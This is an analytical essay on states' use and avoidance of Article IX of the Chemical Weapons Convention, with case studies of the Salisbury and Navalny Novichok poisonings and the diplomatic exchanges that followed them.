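Any state that demands an inspection can face one in return. Tucker lists the fear of a retaliatory request among the considerations that would affect the timing and target of a first inspection. This fear is most plausible for countries with many secret sites. In exercises at American military bases, hosts tended to tell inspectors as little as possible in their opening briefings. In a British exercise, someone playing the requesting state's observer had orders to collect intelligence. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something.

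Britain concluded from its own trials that there was less to fear. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that owners could provide some form of access to even the most sensitive buildings. The fear also does not explain why states with little to hide did not request inspections. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at its Guantanamo Bay base, and Iran complained in 2003 that American legislation was contrary to the treaty, but neither requested an inspection. They may have feared other retaliation, such as sanctions, or thought that the evidence was weak.

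The convention's penalty for abusive requests is a separate deterrent. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, complained in Geneva that some members wrongly portrayed challenge inspections as an abuse of political power. The next year the review conference reminded states to refrain from "unfounded or abusive" requests. A government considering a request could conclude that its opponents were ready to call it abusive.

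The abuse clause applies only to challenge inspections, so it cannot explain why the Council had received no clarification requests by 2003. Even for challenge inspections, the costs a state could face under the clause seem unlikely to have deterred the United States, though the stigma might have mattered more.

### Accusing a partner

Formal steps are also awkward between governments that need each other. The workshop participants thought many countries would see an inspection request made without earlier private talks as a "slap in the face". A Council request is milder, but all members learn of it, and a trading partner or ally might resent that more than the question itself.

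The American choice of whom to accuse in 2003 supports this explanation. Rademaker accused Iran, with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. He mentioned his government's work with Sudan on earlier concerns. He did not name China or Russia, although American officials had been discussing compliance with China since 1998 and with Russia since the previous year. He described other suspected members only as having "representatives here in this room". The United States also wanted Russia to finish a plant for destroying Russian chemical weapons, and Rademaker announced in the same speech that Washington would spend $160.9 million on it that year.

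The United States treated these countries differently, but that does not prove that trade or diplomacy was the reason. Its talks with China were making progress, and it may have named Iran because its suspicions of Iran were stronger. It also discussed both China and Russia openly in its 2011 report to Congress.

### Whether anyone needed the formal steps

Most members had no serious doubts about any other member's compliance, and routine inspections were confirming the destruction of declared stocks. Rademaker himself said that the overwhelming majority of members obeyed the central ban. On this view, most states did not use Article IX because they had no dispute to settle.

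But the governments that did have doubts were not satisfied with routine inspection. Rademaker complained that declarations and inspections often gave members too little information to be confident that others were complying, and he doubted that inspectors could catch a determined cheat. Much of the American concern about Iran and Russia was also about what they had not declared, which routine inspections do not cover. Satisfaction with routine inspection may explain why some 180 members were quiet, but it does little to explain the behavior of the others.

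States kept most concerns out of the formal procedure largely because they had easier routes. The Secretariat could deal with incomplete declarations by asking states about them, and special missions handled the Syrian cases from 2013. Denmark could go to the Council without anyone having accused it. The workshop participants also recommended matching the procedure to the problem, preferring bilateral talks for a minor concern and an inspection for a serious one, such as the production of chemical weapons or repeated refusal to declare a plant.

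By that standard, the United States should have escalated its concerns about Iran. The accusation was about as serious as one can be, and private talks had failed by 2004. There was no obvious easier route left, yet the State Department was still reporting the matter as unresolved in 2017. Something other than convenience must have held Washington back. Fear of an inconclusive inspection seems the most likely reason, given how American officials spoke about inspections.

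Sudan may be a case where the private route worked. It is not among the six countries in the 2011 report, which suggests that the American concerns had eased, though the report does not explain how.

### Whether an unused right loses its force

By 2002, some officials and analysts already feared that challenge inspections would lose their political credibility if no state requested one soon. Participants at a workshop agreed that the first request was overdue and that one or two a year would be good for the convention. They argued that each year without a request made the eventual first one more dramatic. Other governments would expect it to expose a clear violation, which made it even harder to request. The participants did not think challenge inspections could still be called a normal part of verification.

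The opposing view is that a right can deter without being exercised. A government thinking of hiding nerve agent must consider that inspectors could arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice and ask to see the site within days, even if they have never done so elsewhere. Bolton made a version of this argument in 2002, describing challenge inspections as both a deterrent to would-be violators and a fact-finding tool. The European Union told the review conference that they "must remain a credible instrument". These claims don't require frequent inspections, but they do require violators to believe that a state would use the right if necessary.

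The absence of requests does not show whether the right to request an inspection deterred cheating, because successful deterrence leaves no evidence. Syria is the most relevant case, and it favours the pessimists. Assad's government kept undeclared weapons after joining in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017, when any member could have requested an inspection of a suspected site. He had strong military reasons to run the risk, so he might not have been deterred even if other states had used the right in the 1990s. But he evidently did not consider it much of a threat, and he was correct that nobody would invoke it against him.

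Supporters of more frequent use have difficulty finding a suitable first case. The workshop participants discussed whether a state should request an inspection merely to restore the mechanism's credibility. Some wanted to lower the political and evidentiary threshold, but they recognised that many members would object. They concluded that an unfounded request could do as much damage as no requests. The Arms Control Association (2021), a research and advocacy group in Washington, later urged members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections", so the argument had changed little in two decades.

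### What the members said together

At the 2003 review conference, states disagreed over how soon a state should be able to demand an inspection. Speaking for China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, Malaysia called challenge inspections a "last resort" that should form part of the process of consultation and fact-finding. Britain insisted that a state could request one at any time without consulting first, and the European Union submitted a legal analysis to support that reading. Kelle notes that the conference avoided the choice by repeating the convention's wording in its final document.

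Iran took a different position, directed at the United States. Two days after Rademaker's speech, Deputy Foreign Minister Khoshro argued in *Statement to the First Review Conference* (2003) that the OPCW was the only body competent to verify compliance. He said states with concerns should pursue them through the convention's mechanism and "be abided by the results". This was a fair objection to an accusation made without a formal request. It also suited Iran, because a promise to accept the results, which Article IX does not contain, would have bound the United States even if an inspection was inconclusive.

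The conference encouraged members to make full use of bilateral consultations and asked the Council to settle the remaining disagreements about challenge inspections. It did not criticise any member for failing to use the formal steps. Members found it difficult to agree at later meetings. The 2018 review conference ended without consensus, and its chairperson issued a report on his own authority (OPCW, 2018). The Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* reports that Russia and Syria blocked the 2023 final document because it mentioned Syria's use of chemical weapons.

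### How later disputes could test the explanations

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same government, but they lead to different expectations about which states will use Article IX, when, and which step they will choose.

| Explanation | What later disputes should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Protecting intelligence sources | States make formal requests when they can rely on public evidence, such as laboratory results or press reports |
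| Fear of retaliation | States with few secret sites make requests more readily than major military powers |
| Fear of an inconclusive inspection | States ask formal questions but avoid inspections, above all when the suspect has had time to remove evidence |
| The abuse clause | States avoid only inspections, and use the Council freely |
| Cost of accusing a partner | Requests follow a breakdown in relations, or come from a group of states that share the cost |
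| Satisfaction with routine inspection | Requests appear soon after a serious suspicion that routine inspection cannot address |
| Easier routes elsewhere | States turn to Article IX when the other routes are closed, or when only the suspected state can supply the answer |

Some of these results would be hard to interpret. A large group of co-signatories might be sharing the diplomatic consequences of an accusation or trying to make it more persuasive. States would also stop short of inspections whether they were deterred by the abuse clause or by the fear of an inconclusive inspection. Separating these two explanations would require a case in which the evidence was unlikely to disappear, such as contaminated soil at a known site. If a government with a strong suspicion still did not request an inspection there, the fear of finding nothing would be a poor explanation.

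## Salisbury, 2018: Britain's deadline and Russia's demand for Article IX

The first later dispute that could test these explanations began on 4 March 2018 in Salisbury, England. A nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer and double agent, his daughter Yulia, and Nick Bailey, a police detective. All three survived. On 12 March Britain publicly accused Russia and gave it about a day to explain. Russia replied that Article IX entitled it to a formal request and ten days to answer. Over the next six weeks the two governments argued about procedure almost as much as about the poisoning.

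### From the poisoning to the expulsions

British police announced on 7 March that the substance was a nerve agent, according to McLeish's chapter *The Skripal case* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. On 12 March the Prime Minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that it belonged to a group of agents called Novichok and that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible (*PM Commons statement on Salisbury incident*, 2018). She gave four reasons: the government laboratory at Porton Down had identified the agent, Russia had produced it before, Russia had a record of assassinations, and the British government believed that Moscow regarded some defectors as legitimate targets. An outside laboratory could check only the first of these.

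May saw two plausible explanations: either the Russian state had carried out the attack, or it had lost control of the agent and someone else had obtained it. That afternoon the Foreign Secretary, Boris Johnson, summoned the Russian ambassador and asked him which it was. He also demanded that Russia disclose its Novichok programme to the OPCW, and gave Russia until the end of the next day to reply.

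Russia replied in the Executive Council on 13 March. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, its representative, Alexander Shulgin (2018), called the deadline "absolutely unacceptable". He said that if Britain seriously suspected Russia, it should use Article IX, paragraph 2, which gave Russia up to ten days to respond. He warned that Russia would want material evidence, and said Britain could legitimately ask the Secretariat for an independent laboratory analysis. In a document that the United Nations (2018) later circulated, Russia added that its embassy had sent London a note verbale on 12 March proposing a joint investigation.

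Britain did not wait for the Article IX process that Russia demanded. In *PM Commons Statement on Salisbury incident response* on 14 March, Theresa May (2018) held the Russian state culpable and announced the expulsion of 23 diplomats whom Britain had identified as undeclared intelligence officers. In the following weeks, 27 countries and NATO expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, and Russia expelled diplomats in return.

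### The technical assistance visit

Britain asked the Secretariat for a technical assistance visit, and its letter reached the other members on 16 March. It asked only that the OPCW's experts collect their own samples and identify the chemical. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), the full team arrived on 21 March and collected samples from the places where the Skripals had reportedly come into contact with the agent, and biomedical samples from all three victims. On 23 March the samples reached the OPCW's laboratory, where staff divided them in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion of each. Two designated laboratories tested the environmental samples and another two tested the biomedical ones. The Secretariat did not tell any government which laboratories it had chosen.

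The visit suited Britain because it did not need Russia's cooperation and left the criminal investigation to the British police. Britain also controlled who saw the report, though it chose to share it with every member. A challenge inspection would have been much harder. The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders pointed out in The Trench's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that Britain would have needed extremely precise information about where Russia made or stored the agent. If someone had recently made a small amount, there might have been no place to inspect. Britain's choice therefore fits the idea that governments avoid inspections that might find nothing.

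The Secretariat delivered its report to Britain on 11 April, according to the UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting*. The laboratories confirmed the British identification and found the agent almost free of impurities. Impurities are one clue to a weapon's origin, so the agent's purity made it harder to trace. The report did not identify who had made or used the agent, and Britain had not asked the Secretariat to find out.

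Russia disputed the chemistry as well. On 14 April its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to be quoting a confidential report by a Swiss laboratory that had found traces of the incapacitating agent BZ and a precursor. The Director-General explained four days later that the precursor came from a control sample, which the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared as a quality check. The Swiss delegation told the Council that a report from its laboratory would not have contained the kind of language Lavrov quoted.

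### Samples, consular access and lists of questions

Russia wanted a portion of the samples and its own experts in the investigation. Ambassador Peter Wilson had already told the Council on 14 March that nothing in the convention required Britain to give Russia samples from a criminal investigation (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*, 2018). Russia also demanded consular access to the Skripals, whom it described as Russian citizens. It sent four lists of questions in late March and April.

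| Date | Sent to | Number of questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Britain | 14 | Why Britain had refused consular access; whether it had developed Novichok agents itself |
| 31 March | France | 10 | Why France had joined the technical investigation; what evidence Britain had given it |
| 1 April | OPCW | 13 | What material Britain had supplied; whether Russia would see it |
| 13 April | Britain | Not reported | Sent under Article IX, with a request for answers by 17 April |

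TASS's *Moscow sends note to London listing questions on Skripal case* describes Russia's first list of questions, sent to London, and Proto Thema's *Moscow confronts London with 14 questions on fabricated Skripal case* (2018) reproduces some of them. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's questions to France regarding the Skripal case fabricated against Russia* (2018) contains the opening questions to Paris. The questions to the OPCW come from Sputnik's *Russian Foreign Ministry Releases 13 Questions Addressed to OPCW on Skripal Case* (2018) and TASS. McLeish reports that Russia also asked the OPCW to name the team's leader and the laboratories. The Director-General said that the Secretariat gave such details only to the state hosting a visit.

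### The vote on a joint investigation

On 30 March Russia requested a special meeting of the Council, which took place on 4 April, a week before the Secretariat reported to Britain. Russia submitted a draft decision for a joint British-Russian investigation. In a second statement to the Council, Shulgin said that if Britain did not want to work with Russia alone, it could accept an international team that included its allies. He said that Russia would accept the results of an investigation based on irrefutable facts, but that no proper investigation was possible without Russian experts.

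Britain refused to investigate jointly with Russia. In its *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2018), the UK delegation to the OPCW argued that the convention does not require a victim to investigate together with the likely perpetrator, and that doing so would be "perverse". The convention's rules for challenge inspections support Britain's position, because they bar nationals of both states in the dispute from the inspection team. Paragraph 2 of Article IX lets two states agree on any joint procedure, so Russia could propose one and Britain could decline.

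The draft received six votes in favour and 15 against, with 17 abstentions. Two members were absent and one was not entitled to vote, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*. A source told Reuters that China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran supported Russia (The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning* (2018)). TASS reported that Russia's embassy in the Netherlands claimed the backing of 14 countries. The embassy's list included Russia itself and states without a seat on the Council.

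A decision of substance needs 28 votes, so the draft would have failed even if all 17 abstaining members had supported it. More members abstained than voted with Britain, so Johnson overstated the result when he presented it as the international community standing with Britain. Panama, for example, urged the two countries to hold a constructive dialogue, while Canada called the draft a "time-wasting attempt at legal obfuscation".

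### Did Britain have to ask first?

Shulgin complained on 4 April that Britain treated bilateral consultation as optional when Article IX required it. Lavrov went further and said the British ultimatum broke the convention.

Russian officials were the main advocates of this reading. Russia objected that taking the matter to the UN Security Council violated the convention, but no other Council member agreed, according to The Conversation's *Why Russia is wrong to claim that Britain violated the Chemical Weapons*. That article is a legal defence of Britain that relies mainly on the wording of paragraph 2, under which states "should, whenever possible" talk first. It also argues that the paragraph cannot be the only remedy, because a state under chemical attack would then have to send its attacker a question and wait ten days before defending itself.

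The argument from the wording is persuasive. The example of an armed attack is less persuasive, because Britain was not fending off a continuing attack and could have sent a letter without weakening its defences, but Britain needs only the first argument. Zanders, who is not defending either government, also concludes that no procedure in Article IX is necessarily a prerequisite for another, and that a state can use several at once.

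Russia could have made a stronger case from paragraph 1, which says that states "shall" consult and cooperate. But states can do so directly, through the OPCW or through the UN, and by the end of 14 March Britain had summoned the ambassador, briefed the Council twice and gone to the Security Council. Russia could reply that announcing a verdict is not consulting. That is a fair criticism of May's speech, in which she both put the question to Russia and concluded that it was probably guilty. A breach would be harder to show, because paragraph 1 does not say when consultation must begin.

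May expelled the diplomats under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which lets a government send diplomats home without giving a reason. Britain therefore did not need to show a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention first.

Britain was therefore within its rights, but it departed from the order the convention recommends, and following that order would have done it little harm. If Johnson had handed the ambassador a note verbale citing paragraph 2 on 12 March, the answer would have been due on 22 March, while the OPCW's team was still collecting samples. Britain could have expelled the diplomats in the meantime. Russia could not then have claimed that nobody had asked it properly.

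Zanders similarly warned in The Trench's *Geopolitical manoeuvring behind Skripal* that British reluctance to use the procedure would feed a certain narrative. *Salisbury*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, describes a worry that may partly explain this reluctance. Paragraph 2 requires no further action after a reply, so Moscow might have expected to emerge with a "clean bill of health". Britain could have prevented that by taking an inadequate reply to the Council.

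### The question of 12 March as a request

Wilson told the Council that Britain had "asked for clarification". Zanders likewise thought the summons looked like a consultation under Article IX. Paragraph 2 prescribes no form for a request, so a foreign secretary's question to an ambassador could count as one.

The Conversation defends Britain on the opposite ground, arguing that paragraph 2 did not apply because Britain had no doubt about compliance to clear up. It says Britain had already concluded that Russia was involved and wanted to know only how.

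Britain cannot argue both that Russia failed to give a reply the convention required and that Russia did not have ten days to give it. The duty to provide sufficient information and the ten days to do so apply only if Johnson made a request under Article IX.

Wilson's version fits the facts better. Shulgin himself complained that both of May's explanations presumed that Russia had undeclared chemical weapons, and whether it had them is a question of compliance. Britain may have been nearly certain of the answer, but paragraph 2 does not exclude states that already have a strong opinion.

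On that view, Russia's reply was due by 22 March. The British delegation said on 4 April that it had received no substantive response. Russia had repeatedly denied involvement. Shulgin told the Council that a presidential decree had ended all military chemical work in 1992 and that the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's stocks in 2017. But that confirmation covered only the stocks Russia had declared, and Britain was asking about an agent that Russia had not declared.

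Shulgin justified the refusal to say more by pointing out that Britain had supplied no evidence, but paragraph 2 does not require any. His better objection was that Britain had offered Russia only two answers, both of them confessions. Russia could still have given a third, such as an account of what became of the Soviet Novichok research. In September its ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the Russian Federation had never developed, produced or stockpiled Novichok agents. That claim was specific, but it came almost six months after Britain's question and did not cover the Soviet period.

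### One day or ten

Britain justified its deadline by the gravity of the attack. Wilson argued that Article IX does not stop a state that has suffered a chemical attack from asking for a quick answer. The Conversation adds that a state must answer "as soon as possible", so the ten-day limit does not entitle it to delay its reply.

Both points are right, but neither allows the requesting state to set a shorter deadline. Britain broke no rule by asking for an answer within a day, but the convention did not require Russia to reply that quickly. On 14 March, May could treat Russia's response as politically damning, but Russia had not yet missed a deadline in the convention.

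One of the two British questions, whether Russia had lost control of a nerve agent, was urgent because more of the agent might have been in circulation. On 30 June, more of it poisoned Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess in the nearby town of Amesbury. A truthful answer in March might have helped the police search for the remaining agent, although a government that had ordered the attack was unlikely to give one.

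Russia then weakened its argument for ten days to reply by claiming urgency for its own questions. Late on 13 April it sent Britain questions under Article IX and asked for answers by 17 April. Britain had earlier claimed urgency for its questions to Russia, but now it also insisted on ten days. TASS's *London to answer Moscow's questions on Skripal case by April 23* reported that Wilson told the Council Britain would take up to the ten days the convention allowed and share its response with all members.

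### Russia's questions as requests

An accused state can also use paragraph 2 if its questions concern compliance, and some of Russia's questions of 31 March do. If Britain had developed Novichok agents, Russia could properly ask for what purpose and in what quantity, even though the convention allows work on protection against chemical weapons.

Other questions fall outside paragraph 2 of Article IX. Those about consular access have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The questions to France mostly concerned its part in a British investigation and hardly suggested that France had broken the convention. The whole list for the OPCW is also excluded, since the duty to reply binds only states. A state that receives a mixed list should answer the questions about compliance and can ignore the rest.

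Russia's list of questions of 13 April is the clearest case of an Article IX request, because Russia invoked the article and Britain accepted that the ten-day limit applied. The only Article IX request that both governments recognised therefore came from the accused state. Sputnik (2018), a Russian state outlet, later quoted Shulgin as calling the British reply an "empty response" that left Russia's main questions unanswered. Britain had said much the same about Russia in March, and Article IX does not appoint anyone to judge whether either complaint was justified. Russia again sent questions back to its accusers after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020.

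Shulgin was also inconsistent about the visit. On 13 March he said that Britain could legitimately seek independent analysis through the Secretariat. On 4 April, while that analysis was under way, he said that the convention had no provision for it. Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), expressly covers the evaluation of chemicals, including those not on the Schedules, and Iraq had used it after chemical attacks in 2016 and 2017.

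### The attribution decision of June 2018

The OPCW could identify the poison used in Salisbury, but it had no authority to say who was responsible. Reuters reported in The Moscow Times (2018) that Britain, supported by France, Germany and the United States, proposed to change that. Russia opposed the proposal. According to SIPRI, Britain submitted a revised draft four days before the special session of the Conference began, and the members adopted the decision by a majority vote.

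The decision dealt mainly with Syria, but it also lets the Director-General help other members find perpetrators. A state in Britain's position could now get help identifying the attacker, not just a laboratory result, without the suspect's consent or a clarification request. This made Article IX less necessary for states that had been attacked, but it did not help states that suspected a hidden stockpile abroad.

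The vote weakened the habit of deciding by consensus. CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, recounts that members could not agree by consensus on the 2019 budget, which included money for attribution. Pakistan complained that the decision had upset the balance between the Secretariat and the organs in which governments sit. The UN General Assembly normally adopts its annual resolution on the convention by consensus, but in December 2018 it had to vote, and the resolution passed with 152 votes in favour, seven against and 22 abstentions.

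The members agreed more about the chemicals themselves. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of agents to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed adding five. Both proposals covered the Salisbury agent. In January 2019 the Council adopted the three countries' proposal, and in February it rejected Russia's, mainly because of doubts about the fifth family. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both went to the Conference. After Russia revised its text, no delegation that spoke on the opening day of the November session opposed either proposal.

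### The death of Dawn Sturgess

Sturgess died on 8 July 2018, and Rowley recovered. At Britain's request the OPCW sent experts again, and in September it reported that the chemical was the same one that had poisoned the Skripals. The police had found a small bottle containing the agent at a purity of 97 to 98%. That September prosecutors charged two Russians, who had travelled under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, over the Salisbury attack. May told Parliament that both were officers of Russian military intelligence. Nebenzia called the case "the same litany of lies".

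In December 2025 an independent British inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, delivered in March 2026, Britain's representative, Chris Rampling, said that Sturgess had handled a perfume bottle that Russian intelligence agents had used against the Skripals and then thrown away in a local street. The inquiry's conclusion has no formal effect under the convention, but on this account the answer to the question Johnson put to the ambassador in 2018 is that the Russian state carried out the attack, and that nobody had stolen the nerve agent from it.

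## The questions to Russia over the 2020 poisoning of Navalny

Two years after Salisbury, a nerve agent from the same family poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In 2018 Britain and Russia had disputed whether Britain had made a formal request. This time both sides cited Article IX, paragraph 2, in writing, and each accused the other of not answering. Russia wrote first, to Germany, in September 2020. A year later 45 states sent Russia four questions, and Russia replied with its own list of questions.

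### The tests in Berlin

Navalny collapsed on 20 August 2020 on a flight from Tomsk, in Siberia, to Moscow. The pilot landed in Omsk, where doctors put him on a ventilator and gave him atropine, an antidote to nerve agents. Two days later a medical flight took him to the Charité hospital in Berlin. On 2 September the German government announced that a military laboratory had found a Novichok agent in his samples. France and Sweden each tested new samples at Germany's request and confirmed the result (Maire 2022, *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe).

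Germany also asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. On 6 September OPCW experts watched hospital staff take blood and urine, then carried the samples to the OPCW's laboratory, which sent them to two designated laboratories. A month later the Secretariat reported traces of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a substance that blocks an enzyme the nerves need. Its structure resembled the Novichok agents that members had added to Schedule 1 in 2019, but the chemical itself was not on any of the Schedules. It could still be a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

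Five laboratories had now reached the same conclusion, but none could identify who was responsible. The 2018 attribution decision did not help either, because it assists a state investigating a chemical attack on its own territory, and in this case that state was Russia.

With Germany's permission, the Secretariat published a summary of its findings that left out the chemical's formula. The omission was Russia's main complaint for the next year.

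### Russia's two requests in 2020

On 23 September 2020 Russia sent Germany a note under paragraph 2 demanding test results, "biomaterials, and other clinical samples" within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Russia's representative, Alexander Shulgin, proposed that the Director-General tell all members about the note. Germany replied on 2 October, within the deadline, but Russia called the reply unsatisfactory. Russia later complained that France and Sweden had not replied to its Article IX requests at all, a complaint that was justified if true.

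In its other request, on 1 October, Russia asked the OPCW to send experts to the country. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, answered the next day that a team could leave at short notice, and asked for more details (Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Responds to Russian Federation Request Regarding Allegations of Chemical Weapons Use* (2020)). Arias and Russia then exchanged letters until December, and the OPCW (2020) published them with Russia's agreement.

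Russia wanted the experts to discuss the Omsk and Berlin results in Moscow, and then to test what was left of the Omsk samples with Russian specialists. The joint tests would take place at an OPCW-certified government laboratory in St Petersburg, using equipment and reagents that the OPCW would bring.

Arias set four conditions: Navalny's consent to the use of his medical records and samples, confidentiality with no journalists present, an agreement on the team's legal immunities, and access to the records and test results in Russia. By 9 December only confidentiality seemed settled. Shulgin argued that Russian investigators did not need Navalny's consent, and that OPCW inspectors had worked in Russia for years without any doubt about their immunities. Arias replied that the treaty's standing immunities cover inspections but not technical assistance visits, and that Britain and Germany had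 signed such agreements before their own visits. He also refused the joint tests, because the Secretariat had never done any on such a visit, and offered instead to send any samples from Russia straight to designated laboratories.

Shulgin's main argument was that the state requesting a visit decides its terms. The treaty gives him some support, because Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), prescribes no procedure, and he could fairly ask where the "standard procedures" that others cited were written down. But the right to ask for help does not oblige the Secretariat to change how it tests samples. A joint result from a Russian government laboratory would also have convinced few of the governments that suspected Russia.

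Arias's offer would have suited Russia if it was innocent. Russia maintained that the Omsk samples contained no poison, and Professor Eddleston, whom Maire consulted on this type of poisoning, said that such compounds remain detectable for months or even years in properly frozen samples. If two independent laboratories had found no poison, Russia would have had far better evidence than its own word. The requirement for Navalny's consent was more awkward because Russia couldn't meet it alone, and Shulgin thought his refusal "wholly predictable". A refusal might have ended the visit even if Russia had accepted everything else, but Russia could then have blamed Navalny.

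On 4 December Shulgin told Arias that the visit had to take place within a week, but it never took place. In a statement to the Council the following March, which the OPCW (2021) circulated, Russia said that it had not withdrawn the request but no longer considered it relevant.

### Four questions from 45 states

Western governments kept raising the case at OPCW meetings, and in October 2021 they turned to the formal procedure. On 5 October Bulgaria told the Council that 45 states would question Russia under paragraph 2 (OPCW, 2021). Britain sent the questions through the Secretariat and asked it to circulate them to every member. Paragraph 2 requires neither step, but they made it clear that a request had been made and when the ten days began, both of which had been uncertain in 2018.

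Bulgaria correctly stressed that the 45 states came from all regional groups, but Liberia was the only African state among them, and Colombia and Honduras were the only ones from Latin America.

The states asked what Russia had done about the use of a chemical weapon on its territory, what its inquiries had found and how this fitted the OPCW's result, what it would do next, and why it had not accepted the usual terms for a visit. novichok.navalny.wiki's *International Position*, a page by Navalny's team, paraphrases all four questions, and Quinn (2021) quotes part of the last in *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. (Quinn's article gives the provision as Article XI, which concerns economic and technological development. The diplomatic notes cite Article IX.)

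Bulgaria based the questions on Article VII, which requires each member to take the measures needed to implement the convention at home. None of them was about whether Russian agents had poisoned Navalny or whether Russia had a Novichok programme. Meier and Kelle (2021) thought that this gave Russia a face-saving way out. Russia could have treated the poisoning as a crime by persons unknown and reported on its investigation without admitting state involvement. But the United States, in supporting the request, stated that Russian agents had poisoned Navalny, which must have made this option less attractive.

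The Hill's *Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired* (2021) called the mildly worded questions weak and the whole effort an "academic exercise". The criticism has some merit. In November a British minister called on Russia to declare its Novichok production to the OPCW, according to the UK government's *26th OPCW Conference of States Parties* (2021), but the four questions had not covered it. Russia could have answered all of them fully without saying where the nerve agent came from.

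### Russia's reply and its counter-questions

Russia replied on 7 October, eight days before its deadline. Its note and enclosures fill 235 pages in the OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021), a title the OPCW also gave to most of the later notes. According to Meier and Kelle, the enclosures included correspondence with the OPCW, exchanges between Russian and Western authorities (some previously confidential), news articles, and parliamentary questions by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland.

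The first annex in this bundle contained an answer. In *The Navalny Case*, his remarks at an online event seven weeks later, Shulgin (2021) said that it explained what the police had done. They had interviewed 230 people, seized more than 100 items, watched hours of security footage, and ordered at least 20 forensic studies and 64 biochemical tests. He said they had found no trace of an organophosphorus compound, the chemical class that includes nerve agents, and had no evidence that anyone had harmed Navalny. The Omsk doctors' probable diagnosis, he said, was a disorder of carbohydrate metabolism that had lowered Navalny's blood sugar.

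The same note put questions to Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, also under paragraph 2, and to the Secretariat. TASS published most of them in English:

| Question | Addressed to |
|---|---|
| Who accompanied Navalny on the flight to Berlin, and for which agency did that person work? | Germany |
| Why did nobody tell Russia about the OPCW's visit to Berlin? | Germany and the Secretariat |
| What was the role of Maria Pevchikh, a colleague of Navalny? | Germany and Britain |
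| Why were there traces of chemicals on a water bottle that Russia says she bought at the airport? | Germany and Britain |
| Why could Russian experts not see the formula? | Germany, France, Sweden and the Secretariat |

Russia asked for answers by 16 October, only nine days away. The Secretariat, which had no duty to reply, did so on 14 October, and the four governments replied on 18 October. Russia accepted that the governments had met the convention's ten-day limit, presumably because it ran from when they received the questions.

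### The replies of 18 October and the notes of November

Germany gave the most detailed reply. It said that the traces on the water bottle from Navalny's hotel room were identical to those in his samples. It also said that nobody from a German authority had been on the medical flight and that it knew nothing about Pevchikh's role. It referred Russia to the OPCW's report for the formula, and complained that Russia had not answered any of the 45 states' questions.

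Britain supported Germany and pointed out that the press had covered Pevchikh's work for Navalny's anti-corruption organisation. France reported that its own analysis had reached the same conclusion. It refused Russia's separate request for help with a criminal inquiry, saying that opening a credible one was primarily Russia's responsibility. Sweden referred the question about the formula to Germany because it had acted at Germany's request (Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning*).

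On 2 November Russia sent a written assessment of these replies, which the OPCW circulated. Russia called them "bereft of substance" and complained that its questions were going round in a circle. Germany had referred Russia to the OPCW's report for the formula, but the OPCW had removed the formula from that report at Germany's insistence. Russia also noted that the published summary never used the word "novichok", although Arias had used it in public. The second point was a quibble, because the summary cites the Schedule 1 entries for the Novichok agents by number.

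Britain sent a further note on 5 November. Russia responded on 15 November with a note that is also in the OPCW's records. In it, Russia quoted the requirement of paragraph 2 in full, accused the four governments of failing to meet it, and repeated the counter-questions, but did not answer the 45 states' questions. On 18 November Britain had the original request circulated to the UN General Assembly and Security Council (United Nations' *Letter dated 18 November 2021 from the Permanent Representative* (2021)).

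### Were the answers sufficient?

Paragraph 2 calls for sufficient information and an explanation. At the Conference on 29 November, the UK delegation to the OPCW claimed that Russia had "made no attempt to answer". That claim goes too far if one counts everything Russia had said by then.

| What the 45 states asked | Russia's answer | Measured against paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it had done | Interviews, seizures and laboratory tests | Mostly sufficient in form |
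| What it had found, and how this fitted the OPCW's result | No poison; the substance appeared only after Navalny left Russia | Insufficient, because it does not account for the evidence from inside Russia |
| What it would do next | Nothing more until Western governments shared their evidence | An answer, but one that leaves the doubt as it was |
| Why it had refused the usual terms for a visit | No standard terms exist, and the requesting state sets them | Sufficient, though open to dispute |

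Anyone who accepts Russia's theory that the poison appeared abroad has to explain why the Omsk hospital took Navalny to its acute poisoning department and treated him with atropine. Maire also cites a press report from 25 August 2020, according to which a Kremlin spokesperson said that the Charité's finding of a cholinesterase inhibitor "only repeats what doctors in Omsk already knew". Russia's answer in 2021 contradicts that statement.

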